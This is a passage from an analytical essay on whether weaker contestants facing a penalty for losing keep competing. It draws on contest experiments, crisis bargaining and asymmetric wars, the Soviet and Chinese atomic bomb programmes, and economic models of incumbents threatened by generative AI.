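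The Innsbruck results make it plausible that a penalty for losing reduces outright quitting, but the Munich results give reason to doubt that raising the stakes closes the gap between less able and stronger contestants. None of the experiments described here compared a weaker contestant's effort with and without an unavoidable penalty. The Munich design would allow this comparison with one change, a deduction from every loser's earnings whether or not the student had bought a ticket.

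## Weaker sides with more at stake in war and crisis bargaining

The students in those experiments could lose a few euros, whereas a state that loses a war or backs down in a crisis can lose territory or its independence. Scholars have argued for decades that a weaker side can beat a stronger one if it has more at stake. Some historical evidence supports this, but the effect of high stakes is hard to separate from that of other advantages.

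In *Arms races between and within species*, Dawkins and Krebs (1979) called a similar idea in biology the life-dinner principle. The rabbit runs faster than the fox because it is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. A fox can still have cubs after losing a chase, but a rabbit that loses will have no more young. Natural selection therefore removes slow rabbits faster than slow foxes, and over many generations the rabbits can become faster than the foxes.

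McLean, Herberstein and Kokko, in *Asymmetric arms races between predators and prey*, contrast this with the rare-enemy principle. If foxes are rare, few rabbits meet one, so selection for speed is weak even though a meeting may be fatal. The effect of a possible loss depends on both its size and the chance of facing it.

The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named work.

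### Resolve and power

Resolve is how much loss or risk a side will accept rather than concede. The balance of resolve compares the two sides' resolve, whereas the balance of power compares their capabilities, such as soldiers, missiles and factories. A larger stake usually increases resolve, but two governments with the same stake can differ in how much hardship they will accept.

Steven Rosen's 1972 chapter *War Power and the Willingness to Suffer* treats the willingness to accept losses as critical in wars between unequal sides, according to *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975). A stronger side that inflicts ten casualties for every one it suffers will still give up first if the weaker side will accept more than ten times as many casualties.

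Mack tried to explain where such a difference comes from. Insurgents fighting a distant power cannot invade its homeland, while the distant power may already occupy theirs. The war is therefore "total" for the insurgents and "limited" for their opponent, where other uses compete with the war for money and recruits. Mack notes that even at the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, the United States had less than a quarter of one percent of its population there. As costs rise without a victory, opposition at home grows until the government withdraws. The insurgents can therefore win without winning a major battle, provided they are not destroyed first.

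### How much risk each side will run

Nuclear weapons give a weaker side a different way to prevail. No government could plausibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose if it would be destroyed too. But it can take steps that raise the risk that a crisis will get out of control, as Powell explains in *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship*. The best-known example of this brinkmanship is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) model in *We haven't got but one more day* as a game of chicken that unfolds over time.

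A simple calculation shows how much risk a side should accept. Suppose it gets *V* if its rival backs down, −*L* if it concedes, and −*D* if there is a disaster. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if it stands firm, and suppose the rival backs down if there is no disaster. Standing firm is better than conceding if

(1 − *r*)*V* − *rD* > −*L*, so *r* < (*V* + *L*)/(*V* + *D*).

This limit, called the critical risk, is the side's stake divided by how much worse off it would be after a disaster than after a victory.

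The table shows the critical risk for the leader and laggard in the earlier examples, who value winning at 100 and 40. Each loses 400 in a disaster.

| Penalty for conceding | Leader's critical risk | Laggard's critical risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9% |
| 60 on the laggard | 20% | 23% |
| 60 on both | 32% | 23% |
| 110 on the laggard | 20% | 34% |

A penalty of 60 on the laggard makes the two stakes equal. The laggard will then run slightly more risk than the leader, because victory is worth less to it and it therefore has less to lose from a disaster. If both sides face the penalty, the leader will run more risk. If conceding meant a loss of 400 for the laggard, as much as the disaster itself, its critical risk would be 100 percent and no threat of disaster would make it concede.

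If both sides knew these figures, the one with the lower critical risk would have no reason to start a crisis. But governments have to guess. Suppose the laggard's critical risk is 23 percent and the leader's is 20 percent, but the laggard wrongly believes the leader will hold out until the risk reaches 30 percent. The laggard then concedes at once, although it would have won by standing firm. Powell (1988), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, concludes that calling brinkmanship a contest of resolve is misleading. In his model, the side with more resolve may lose, and greater resolve can make a state less likely to win.

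Military strength does not appear in the formula. Powell (2015) says in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* that standard accounts leave it out largely by assumption, even though leaders in some real crises seem to have faced a trade-off between power and risk. He adds this trade-off to a model and finds that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is likely to have more resolve. So a weaker defender's resolve can offset some of the challenger's advantage by making the challenger reluctant to use its full strength.

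### Wars that the weaker side won

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) compared Mack's explanation with one based on strategy, using about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because strong states tend to have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the stronger side's figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

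The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars, a high share for such unequal contests, but Arreguín-Toft raised the figure by counting stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side. His sample also includes only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, so it leaves out weak states that gave in without a fight.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the interaction between the two sides' strategies matters most. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces or stop them from advancing. An indirect strategy tries to destroy the enemy's will to fight, as guerrillas do by avoiding battle and wearing down an army, or as a strong state does by bombing or terrorising civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which they used opposite approaches. Opposite-approach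 wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave opposition at home more time to grow.

Foreign support is another possible explanation, since many insurgents got weapons or shelter from another state. Arreguín-Toft found that weaker sides without such support were still three times more likely to win when the two sides used opposite approaches. Foreign support is therefore less likely to explain the effect of strategy, but it may still have made a difference.

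The strategic explanation has weaknesses too. Arreguín-Toft's percentages imply that only about 22 of the wars had opposite approaches, and that the weaker side won about 14 of them. The weaker side won roughly 50 wars in all, so most of its victories came in wars where his theory predicts defeat. He also had to give a single label to wars in which the sides used several strategies at once. He classed Vietnam as an opposite-approach war because he judged that the fight between American regular forces and guerrillas had decided it, so the label depends partly on the result.

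Arreguín-Toft is more convincing when he argues that power is a poor guide to stakes. Before the South African War of 1899–1902, British leaders reasoned that their empire depended on India, that the route to India depended on the Cape, and that Britain therefore had to resist two small republics' demands for independence. U.S. leaders came to see Vietnam as a test of American credibility. Arreguín-Toft says they limited the war because they feared that China would intervene and cause a third world war, not because they cared little about South Vietnam. If he is right, American restraint was a response to the risk of a wider war, as in the brinkmanship models, and is not evidence of a small stake.

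Arreguín-Toft also argues that if Mack were right, weaker sides would have won equally often throughout the two centuries, but they won more often as time went on. This objection is less decisive, because the stakes may also have changed. Nationalism may have made foreign rule harder to bear, and colonies may have become less valuable to the countries that held them.

Mack's own example of Indochina suggests that stakes cannot be the whole explanation. France controlled Indochina for more than 60 years with an army of 15,000, but after 1946 lost to guerrillas there despite sending nearly 200,000 troops. The Vietnamese presumably had much to lose from foreign rule in both periods, but by the second they had found a way to fight without having to match French firepower.

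### Threats that weaker states refused

Wars are a poor sample of confrontations because many disputes end without war. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers threats instead. A compellent threat is meant to make a state change something, for example by giving up territory, whereas a deterrent threat is meant to keep it from acting. Sechser collected 210 cases in which one or more states made an explicit demand of another, backed by a threat of force. He excluded threats made during a war and cases where the challenger had already seized what it wanted.

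The target complied in full in 41 percent of the cases. Stronger challengers did worse:

| Type of challenger | Number of threats | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| Spent more than the target on its military | 163 | 36% |
| Did not spend more | 47 | 60% |
| Had nuclear weapons when the target did not | 33 | 18% |
| Had no such advantage | 177 | 46% |

This does not show that strength makes threats less effective. A weak state presumably threatens only when it cares a great deal about the issue or expects the target to give in, while a strong state can risk a threat that fails. Sechser compares only two variables at a time and recommends more rigorous tests. The table also doesn't measure what either side had at stake.

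A state that refuses a demand can still lose what was demanded. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1990, and an American-led coalition then drove it out.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) attributes these refusals to the damage that giving in does to a state's reputation. Suppose that by giving in, a target would lose territory worth 20 and then another 30 to the further demands this would encourage, while refusing would lead to a war with an expected loss of 40. The target refuses because it would lose 50 by giving in. A challenger that counted only the 20 would expect it to comply. The challenger could have avoided war by offering a payment of more than 10 or by asking for less. Sechser argues that strong challengers are more likely to underestimate the damage to the target's reputation and so offer too little.

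Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, give another reason why a weaker side may not give in. A target gives in only if it believes that doing so will keep it safe, and a more powerful challenger's threats are more credible but its promises of restraint are less credible. They support this with a survey of Americans about an imagined dispute with China, though a survey cannot show how a government would behave.

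Both explanations could fit the same numbers, and neither requires the target to value the territory more than the challenger does. In both, the target refuses because giving in now would leave it worse off later. This is close to a loser penalty, but the challenger's behaviour can change the penalty's size.

There is also evidence that strength helps. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig examined 52 pairings of states in nuclear crises and found that the side with nuclear superiority was more likely to win. He also found some support for the idea that the stakes affected the outcome. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reject the claim about superiority, and Kroenig has criticised their argument. The low success rate in the table above does not settle the dispute, because it comes from threats against states without nuclear weapons, and only one of the six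 successful threats could plausibly have involved using nuclear weapons.

### States that had much to lose and conceded

In 1939, the Soviet Union threatened Finland and the three Baltic states. Finland refused its demands and fought. It lost territory but remained independent. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following year. All four were small neighbours of the Soviet Union and their independence was at risk, so high stakes alone can't explain why only Finland fought.

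According to Mack, people resist only if they see resistance as a realistic alternative to surrender, which may explain such differences. In much of Nazi-occupied Europe, most people thought surrender was the better option until Germany began to lose the war. Communists often led the resistance before then. Surrender meant death for them, while many of their neighbours expected to survive if they stayed quiet.

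If a researcher calls Finland resolved because it fought and Estonia irresolute because it conceded, resolve is only another name for the result and can't explain it. North Vietnam raises a similar problem. In Mack's argument, North Vietnam endured because it was fighting for survival, while Arreguín-Toft attributes its endurance to nationalism and to anger at American bombing. If the bombing increased North Vietnam's resolve, an estimate made before the war would have been too low.

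Joshua Kertzer tried to avoid this circularity in *Resolve in International Politics* (2016) by studying the sources of resolve separately from the outcomes it is supposed to explain. In experiments, he related people's patience, attitude to risk, self-control and concern for honour to their willingness to continue a military intervention as losses grew. He found that these traits affect how people weigh what they would lose by fighting against what they would lose by backing down, so two leaders facing the same loser penalty may respond differently. Kertzer also studied interventions by great powers between 1946 and 2003, but these cases provide more evidence about the resolve of strong states than about that of the weaker states they fought.

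A fair test of the balance of resolve would estimate each side's stakes from evidence that predates the outcome, then compare conflicts with similar balances of power, strategies and outside help. Even this test could misjudge a side's resolve. *Putin is discovering that overwhelming military power can be a curse* (2022), an article from the University of Virginia's Batten public policy school, notes that the Finns' determined defence surprised the Finns themselves.

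### Endurance without capability

A weaker side in a war or crisis can win if it persuades the stronger side to stop. Guerrillas do this by surviving while their opponent's losses mount, and a state in a nuclear crisis does it by raising a risk that both sides share. A laggard in a technology race cannot put this kind of pressure on the leader. If the laggard's citizens accept power cuts and food rationing, the leader loses nothing and can continue its research.

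Resolve alone can't take a laggard further than its budget allows, so hardship helps only if it frees up resources that produce better technology, such as electricity for data centres or money for chips. The life-dinner principle works differently because selection makes later generations of rabbits faster, while a frightened government has to start with the engineers and factories it already has.

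Delay is also less useful in a technology race. A guerrilla army that is undefeated after ten years may be close to winning because its opponent is tired of the war, but a laggard gains from delay only if it improves faster than the leader or copies enough of the leader's work.

The evidence on threats applies more directly, since a leader that threatened force to make a rival stop developing AI would be making a compellent threat. The rival might refuse despite being weaker, because stopping would leave it exposed to whatever the leader demanded next.

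A laggard that cannot win the technology race could also start a different contest. With a stake of 100 and a cost of 1 per unit of progress, it would give up an all-pay race against a leader with a head start of 100. But if 60 of that stake came from fear of losing, it would accept a 23 percent risk of disaster in the brinkmanship example, compared with 20 percent for the leader. It might therefore threaten to sabotage the leader's data centres or go to war. The leader's head start in AI would protect it only if that head start also gave the leader a way to defend itself.

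## The Soviet and Chinese bomb programmes

When the Soviet Union and China set out to build atomic bombs, neither could be the first to have one. The United States used the bomb in August 1945 and was the only country that had it until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. When China decided to build one in January 1955, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb, and France had one too by China's first test on 16 October 1964.

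The Soviet Union and China were both much poorer than the United States, and both spent heavily to become the second and fifth countries with the bomb. Unlike the guerrillas in a long war, they had to match at least part of the leader's technology, so they are a harder test of whether fear keeps a laggard going. The penalty they faced was probably graded, since even a late bomb could deter an attack.

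### Soviet effort before and after Hiroshima

Well before 1945, Soviet leaders knew that a bomb might be possible. In September 1942 the wartime government ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report on whether a bomb could work (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025, *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*). The physicist Igor Kurchatov got a new laboratory the following April. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, who work at the institute that grew out of that laboratory, call the project a strategic priority even then, but in 1944 the laboratory had a staff of only 100, including support workers.

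Kurchatov also had almost no uranium. *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* (Medvedev, 2015) reports that he asked for 200 tonnes of the metal when he had 700 grams of powder left over from before the war. In May 1945 the government set up an enterprise to mine uranium across Central Asia, and by August 2,295 prisoners were working for it (Medvedev, 2015). The effort was therefore already growing before Hiroshima, though from a very low level.

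The Soviet programme started slowly even though spies were supplying information about the American bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on the bomb and spied for the Soviet Union, reported that the United States planned to test it on 10 July 1945 and to use it against Japan if the test succeeded. But Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, distrusted such reports. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) quotes an intelligence officer's letter saying that Beria suspected a trick to make the Soviet Union spend huge sums on work with no future.

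The American test took place on 16 July. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American history project, Stalin showed little interest when President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon to him a week later, but privately told his advisers to speed up Kurchatov's work. In *Stalin and the bomb*, David Holloway (1994) dates the crash programme to after Hiroshima.

On 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree creating a Special Committee to run the project. The Wilson Center's *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945) gives the text. Beria was chairman, and the other eight members included the head of the state planning agency and two physicists. The committee had its own account at the state bank and could decide how much money, labour and material its new industrial directorate needed. Without special permission, no other organisation could interfere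 with the directorate or ask what it was doing. The decree also ordered the committee to exploit uranium in Bulgaria and Czechoslovakia, and Beria to gather more foreign intelligence.

*Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946) records a meeting with Stalin in January 1946. Stalin told him to work "on a Russian scale" and not to look for the cheapest methods. He also promised the scientists country houses and cars, although much of the Soviet Union was in ruins.

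Shamberg (2001) says in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that hundreds of institutes, design offices and factories eventually took part. According to Kirkus Reviews, Holloway's book describes hundreds of thousands of prisoners working in the uranium mines and elsewhere. Holloway (2004) adds in a later review, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, that the hurry led managers to neglect workers' health and safety. The financial cost is hard to estimate because the decree hid the spending in a special budget category and exempted the directorate from registering its staff with the financial authorities.

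### What changed in August 1945

Shamberg attributes Stalin's urgency to a fear that, without the bomb, he was open to American blackmail and even nuclear attack. This looks like a loser penalty raising a laggard's effort, but in the same month everyone also learned that a bomb would work, and the end of the war freed people and materials for other uses.

Knowing that the bomb worked could have been enough by itself to raise spending. Suppose having a bomb would spare a country a loss of 60, and a programme to build one costs 30. If the government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a bomb is possible, the programme is worth 24 on average, less than it costs, so the government should not fund it. Once the government is certain that a bomb is possible, the programme is worth 60, and spending rises from almost nothing to 30, although the country has no more to lose than before. Beria's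 suspicions suggest that doubts of this kind did hold the Soviet programme back.

The war years also suggest that the stake alone does not explain the effort. From 1941 the Soviet Union was fighting for its existence, yet its bomb programme stayed tiny. A weapon that might be ready in five or ten years could not stop the German army, and building it would have taken resources from the tanks and aircraft that could.

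### How the laggard beat the forecasts

American intelligence expected the Soviet programme to take much longer than it did. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the forecasts made by the Central Intelligence Agency and the office that preceded it:

| Date of forecast | Earliest possible Soviet bomb | Most likely date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | 1951 | No date given, but probably not before 1953 |
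| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb five days after the last of these.

The analysts' main mistake was to treat the Soviet Union's shortage of high-grade uranium ore as a limit on what it could produce. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 percent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent. But poor ore only made each tonne of uranium more expensive, and the Soviet government accepted the expense, relying largely on prisoners' labour.

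The analysts had evidence that should have changed their minds. In early 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made only 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts noted that known Soviet uranium reserves could not support a programme of that size. They concluded that the programme must be going badly, rather than that the reserves were larger than they thought.

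Their other mistake was to use the American project as a timetable, because a country that comes second can skip some of the work. According to the Wilson Center's *Soviet Council of Ministers Resolution, No. 1286-525* (1946), the first Soviet design was an analogue of the plutonium bomb that the Americans had tested in New Mexico. Soviet scientists could also work from published American material, and they had help from German specialists such as Nikolaus Riehl, whose team made uranium metal near Moscow.

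The military history blog Weapons and Warfare estimates that Fuchs and another spy, Ted Hall, saved the Soviet Union one to two years. The estimate is uncertain, and Russia was still releasing intelligence files on the project in October 2025, according to TASS's *Russian intelligence declassifies batch of documents related to Soviet atomic project* (2025). If the estimate is about right, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb by 1950 or 1951 without the two spies, still earlier than the Americans thought likely. Soviet nuclear physics had been strong before the war, so Soviet scientists could have done most of the work themselves.

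The United States planned around these forecasts. In a foreword to Shamberg's paper, Raymond Franck, an economist at the U.S. Air Force Academy, says that the containment policy had assumed a usable Soviet bomb was about a decade away. The early test helped cause a major policy review, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. The United States had overestimated its lead and, much as contest theory would predict, had been fairly relaxed while it thought the Soviet Union was far behind.

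### China's decision in 1955

The Chinese leadership had good reason to fear American nuclear weapons. U.S. officials had hinted at using them to end the Korean War, and according to the Nuclear Museum, President Eisenhower considered using them to protect Taiwan from China. In the same period, General Curtis LeMay suggested dropping "a few bombs in proper places like China". Eisenhower's best-known remark, that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons just as one would use a bullet, came in March 1955. Mao Zedong had decided to build a bomb two months earlier, so that remark cannot help to explain his decision.

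Mao had asked the Soviet Union for help first. According to SpaceWar, a defence news site, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev refused to share nuclear weapons secrets and advised China to drop the idea because the country lacked the necessary research and industry. On 15 January 1955, Mao chaired a meeting of senior party leaders and gave the order to build a bomb with or without Soviet help.

As in the Soviet case, fear had made a bomb more desirable, but a bomb had also become easier to imagine. The Jamestown Foundation's *CCP Celebrates 50 Years of Nuclear Achievements* notes that two physicists had just shown Mao a sample of uranium found in southwestern China. A thesis called *China's Bomb* argues that the decision also built on ten years of work by institutions that the Communist government had partly inherited from its predecessor.

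### Soviet help and its withdrawal

China supplied uranium in return for some of the Soviet help it did receive. The Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends* reports that five days after Mao's order, China agreed to export uranium that an earlier draft of the agreement would have kept in the country. In October 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample bomb and the technical data to make its own. It also helped design the plant at Lanzhou that later enriched the uranium for the first Chinese bomb.

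The two governments then fell out. In June 1959 the Soviet Union told China that it would not supply the sample bomb, and in the summer of 1960 it called its experts home. China continued the programme and tested a bomb in 1964. Soviet help had made the early stages easier, but China finished the bomb itself, the most secret part of the work, without it.

The withdrawal raised China's costs, and in the simple models a laggard whose costs rise makes less progress and may give up. But it also meant that China could no longer count on Soviet protection against the United States, which made going without a bomb more dangerous. The second effect may have outweighed the first. China had already paid for much of the plant at Lanzhou, too, so finishing the programme cost less than starting again would have.

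### Building a bomb during a famine

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* quotes guidelines from July 1958 under which China's other reconstruction projects would "have to take second place" to nuclear weapons.

China's bomb programme is commonly estimated to have cost 10.7 billion yuan, in 1957 prices, from 1955 to 1964. That is more than a third of what the Chinese state spent in 1957, but spread over ten years it averages only 3 or 4 percent of that year's spending. The totals understate the burden, because the programme needed engineers, electricity and specialised equipment that were scarce in China.

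Between 1959 and 1961, tens of millions of people in China died in a famine that resulted largely from the government's own policies. In the summer of 1961, Chinese leaders argued over whether the country could still afford the bomb programme, and those who wanted to continue won. Their decision is the strongest evidence from either programme that a frightened government will accept great hardship to avoid staying behind. But it depended on how much the leaders feared losing, and they could impose the hardship on others because they were not starving themselves.

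### Why nobody attacked

A leader with a large advantage can also try to stop a laggard by force. In *Nuclear Politics* (2016), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that some senior American officials argued for attacking the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Debs and Monteiro think the United States held back because the Soviet Union was strong enough to do great damage in a war. The American nuclear arsenal was small in the late 1940s, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of western Europe in response.

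Poor American intelligence probably helped the Soviet Union too. Analysts struggled to follow the work at nuclear sites deep inside the country, and a government that expects its rival to need until 1953 to build a bomb has little reason to start a war in 1948.

The United States came closer to acting against China. The National Security Archive (2001), a research group that collects declassified documents, reports that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending in covert teams, and that American officials discussed military action with Taiwan. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) gives the detailed history. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would take action against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest, and historians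 disagree about whether Kennedy was pressing for a strike.

Other officials doubted that a Chinese bomb was worth a war. According to the National Security Archive, a State Department study of October 1963 accepted that a bomb would help China deter attacks on its territory, but judged that the United States could still do far more damage to China than China could do in return. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's conclusion that "present policies require no change". The title probably gives one study too much credit, since an attack would also have been risky and might only have delayed the programme. Still, in September 1964 President Johnson's advisers chose to let the test go ahead.

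The United States seems to have had different reasons for not attacking the two programmes. War with the Soviet Union would have done the United States too much harm, while a Chinese bomb did not threaten it enough to justify a war. The second reason is more encouraging for a laggard, because a leader may tolerate a rival that wants only enough capability to protect itself.

### When a threatened state gets the bomb

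Debs and Monteiro turn these considerations into a general theory. A state builds a bomb only if it is willing and able to. It is willing if the bomb would add more to its security than the programme costs. It is able if no adversary can credibly threaten to attack the programme before the bomb is built, which depends on whether an attack would be worse for the adversary than living with the bomb.

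The numbers in this table are only illustrative. The programme costs 30, and an adversary would lose 40 if the state got the bomb.

| Type of state | Security gained from a bomb | Adversary's cost of attacking first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, little threat | 10 | 80 | Doesn't want the bomb |
| Strong, serious threat | 40 | 80 | Builds it |
| Weak, serious threat, no ally | 60 | 20 | Wants it but can't build it safely |
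| Weak, serious threat, reliable ally | 10 | 80 | Doesn't want it |
| Weak, serious threat, unreliable ally | 45 | 60 | Builds it |

A weak state without an ally has the most to gain from a bomb but doesn't get one, because a stronger rival can attack its programme first. Contest models usually leave out this possibility. An ally helps deter such an attack but also makes the bomb less necessary. The state therefore builds a bomb only if its ally is strong enough to deter an attacker but not reliable enough to depend on.

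Debs and Monteiro place the Soviet Union in the second row and China in the last. They report that no weak state without a powerful ally has got the bomb, and that every state that got it saw its surroundings as highly threatening. If the adversary expected to lose only 10 from the other state getting the bomb, as the State Department study might suggest for China, attacking at a loss of 20 would not be worthwhile, even against a weak state with no ally.

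China is an awkward case for the theory because by 1964 it had largely lost its ally. For the theory to hold, the Soviet Union must have been unreliable enough for China to want a bomb but committed enough to deter an American attack. Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev gives this some support, since it suggests that he still cared how the Soviet Union would react. But such judgements are easier to make once the outcome is known. An analyst could call any ally unreliable because its partner built a bomb, just as they could call any state resolved because it fought.

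### States that stopped

Studying only the Soviet Union and China would make fear look more powerful than it is, because both succeeded. Debs and Monteiro count more than two dozen states that have had a nuclear programme with a military side. Only ten built a bomb, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

Germany started before anyone else. Its army began a uranium project in 1939, but in early 1942 the army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. That June, the physicist Werner Heisenberg told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that a bomb would take years, and the project continued only as small-scale research on reactors. (Steury describes Heisenberg as having been on the verge of building a bomb when American forces captured him. Most historians would disagree, as his group never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction.)

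By then Germany was at war with the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and its survival was at stake. Yet it kept its bomb programme small, because its leaders thought that the bomb was out of reach for the time being and had little fear that an enemy would build one first. The Soviet Union, which was also fighting for survival, behaved in much the same way until 1945. It expanded its programme after Hiroshima, by which time the German government had fallen.

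In the 1950s, Sweden had some of the most advanced nuclear technology in the world and worried about a Soviet attack. According to Debs and Monteiro, it gave up the idea of a bomb when tensions in Europe eased and it came to believe that it could rely on the United States for help if the Soviet Union attacked, even though Sweden was officially neutral.

South Korea and Taiwan both became interested in the bomb when American support looked less certain. South Korea was alarmed when President Nixon reduced American commitments in Asia. Debs and Monteiro say it stayed non-nuclear because the United States then strengthened its guarantees. Taiwan did not get stronger guarantees, even though its position got worse in the 1970s as the United States made peace with China. The United States pressed Taiwan to stop and imposed intrusive inspections, and Taiwan gave way because even weak American support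 was better than none.

Taiwan shows how an avoidable penalty can override the incentive created by an unavoidable one. It feared Chinese conquest whether or not it built a bomb, but it would lose American protection only if it tried to build one. Losing that protection could have led China to attack long before Taiwan had a bomb to deter it.

### Which explanation fits best

Fear of the leader seems to have been necessary in both the Soviet and the Chinese case, but it doesn't explain why they continued when other states stopped. Taiwan, which stopped, was probably in more danger than the Soviet Union was in 1945. The states differed more in whether they could expect to finish a bomb. The Soviet Union knew that a bomb would work and was too strong to attack easily. China had uranium, early Soviet help and an adversary that decided it could live with a Chinese bomb. Germany thought it had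 too little time, and Taiwan could not risk losing its protector.

The best explanation is therefore that both countries had a high stake and a threshold that looked attainable. In the terms of the earlier models, it was within their reach. Theft and aid lowered the cost of meeting it and probably brought both tests forward, but neither programme depended on them throughout. They might matter more to a state with a smaller budget, which could run out of money if it had to do all the work itself.

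Prestige is harder to rule out, because leaders who want status also talk about security. Jacques Hymans, whose work Debs and Monteiro discuss, argues that leaders with a certain kind of nationalism seek the bomb out of both fear and pride. This could describe Stalin or Mao. Brazil wanted international prestige and had mastered the technology for making weapons-grade material by the 1980s, but it never built a bomb. Its navy minister said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." This suggests that prestige wasn't enough in Brazil's case, though one case can't show that it never matters.

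Etel Solingen offers another rival explanation, that governments that want to keep their economies closed are more likely to seek the bomb. Debs and Monteiro object that Egypt, Iraq and Libya had such governments and never built one. But Iraq tried to build one and its adversaries stopped it, so Solingen could still be right about which governments want the bomb.

Bureaucracy helps explain how fast the programmes moved. The Special Committee could take whatever it needed from the rest of the Soviet economy, and the Chinese programme had a similar claim on scarce resources. But the leaders who granted those powers had already decided the bomb was worth the resources.

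A laggard that wants only to escape a penalty should stop building once it reaches the threshold. China came fairly close to this after its first test, keeping a few hundred warheads at most until about 2020. The Soviet Union went on to build tens of thousands. It may have believed that it had to keep up with the United States for its weapons to survive a first strike, in which case the threshold kept rising as the American arsenal grew. Or the weapons industry and the wish for equal status may have kept the programme growing after the original fear became less important.

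## Technology companies that feared losing their market to generative AI

Companies are a different test of whether fear of losing keeps a contestant in a race. Stalin and Mao could make whole populations pay for an atomic bomb, but a company that fears a rival's technology can spend only its own profits and whatever investors will give it. It can also survive by moving into another business.

Generative AI programs produce text, computer code or pictures on request. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and companies that sold search advertising, homework help or programming advice soon had reason to worry that customers would stop needing them. Economists have argued since the 1960s about how established companies respond to threats like this. The calculations in this section are the author's own unless attributed to a named work.

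### Why a secure monopolist is slow to invent

Suppose a company earns 60 from its existing product and would earn 100 from a new one that replaced it. Inventing the new product would raise the company's earnings by only 40, because it would lose the 60 it already earns. A newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 100. Economists call this the replacement effect, and the argument comes from Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*.

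Arrow proved that a monopolist also has less to gain from smaller inventions that only lower the cost of production. Because a monopolist charges more than competing firms would, it sells fewer units, so a small saving on each unit adds up to less.

The proof assumes that only the monopolist can invent, so the company can't lose its market to a rival's invention. Arrow wrote that a company whose monopoly is temporary and open to newcomers with their own inventions should count as closer to a competitive firm.

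### What changes when a newcomer can win

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. In their model, a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent on the new technology, and whoever spends more gets it. The new technology can therefore hurt the monopolist as well as benefit it.

If today's profit is the zero point, the company in the example has a *V* of 40. If a newcomer's product would make the old one worthless, the company also has an *L* of 60, which raises its stake *V* + *L* from 40 to 100. It would suffer that loss whether or not it had done any research.

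| Situation | Company's gain from winning (*V*) | Company's loss from defeat (*L*) | Company's stake | Newcomer's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else can invent | 40 | 0 | 40 | – |
| Newcomer can win, and the old product becomes worthless | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Newcomer can win, but the old product still sells | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |

In the second row, the threat exactly cancels the replacement effect. In the third, the company would still earn 20 from the old product after losing, while the newcomer would earn 50. Together they would earn 70, compared with 100 for a monopolist, because competition lowers prices. The company therefore has 30 more at stake than the newcomer, and it can keep its monopoly by spending slightly more than the 50 that the patent is worth to the newcomer.

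Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, lists the conditions for this result. The higher spender must be nearly certain to win, the patent must block every other way into the market, and the monopolist must have no existing competitors. The result also weakens if the two sides choose their spending at the same time. In an all-pay auction where the monopolist has 80 at stake and the newcomer has 50, the newcomer stays out 37.5 percent of the time but wins 31 percent of all contests.

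### When the breakthrough could come at any time

*Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984) reaches the opposite conclusion by assuming that invention is uncertain. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely but does not guarantee one. In this model, the established company invests less than the newcomer and so wins less often.

The company keeps earning money from its old product until somebody makes a breakthrough. Suppose the old product brings in 6 a year, the company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year, and the newcomer's chance of a breakthrough is the same at every moment. A breakthrough would make the old product worthless.

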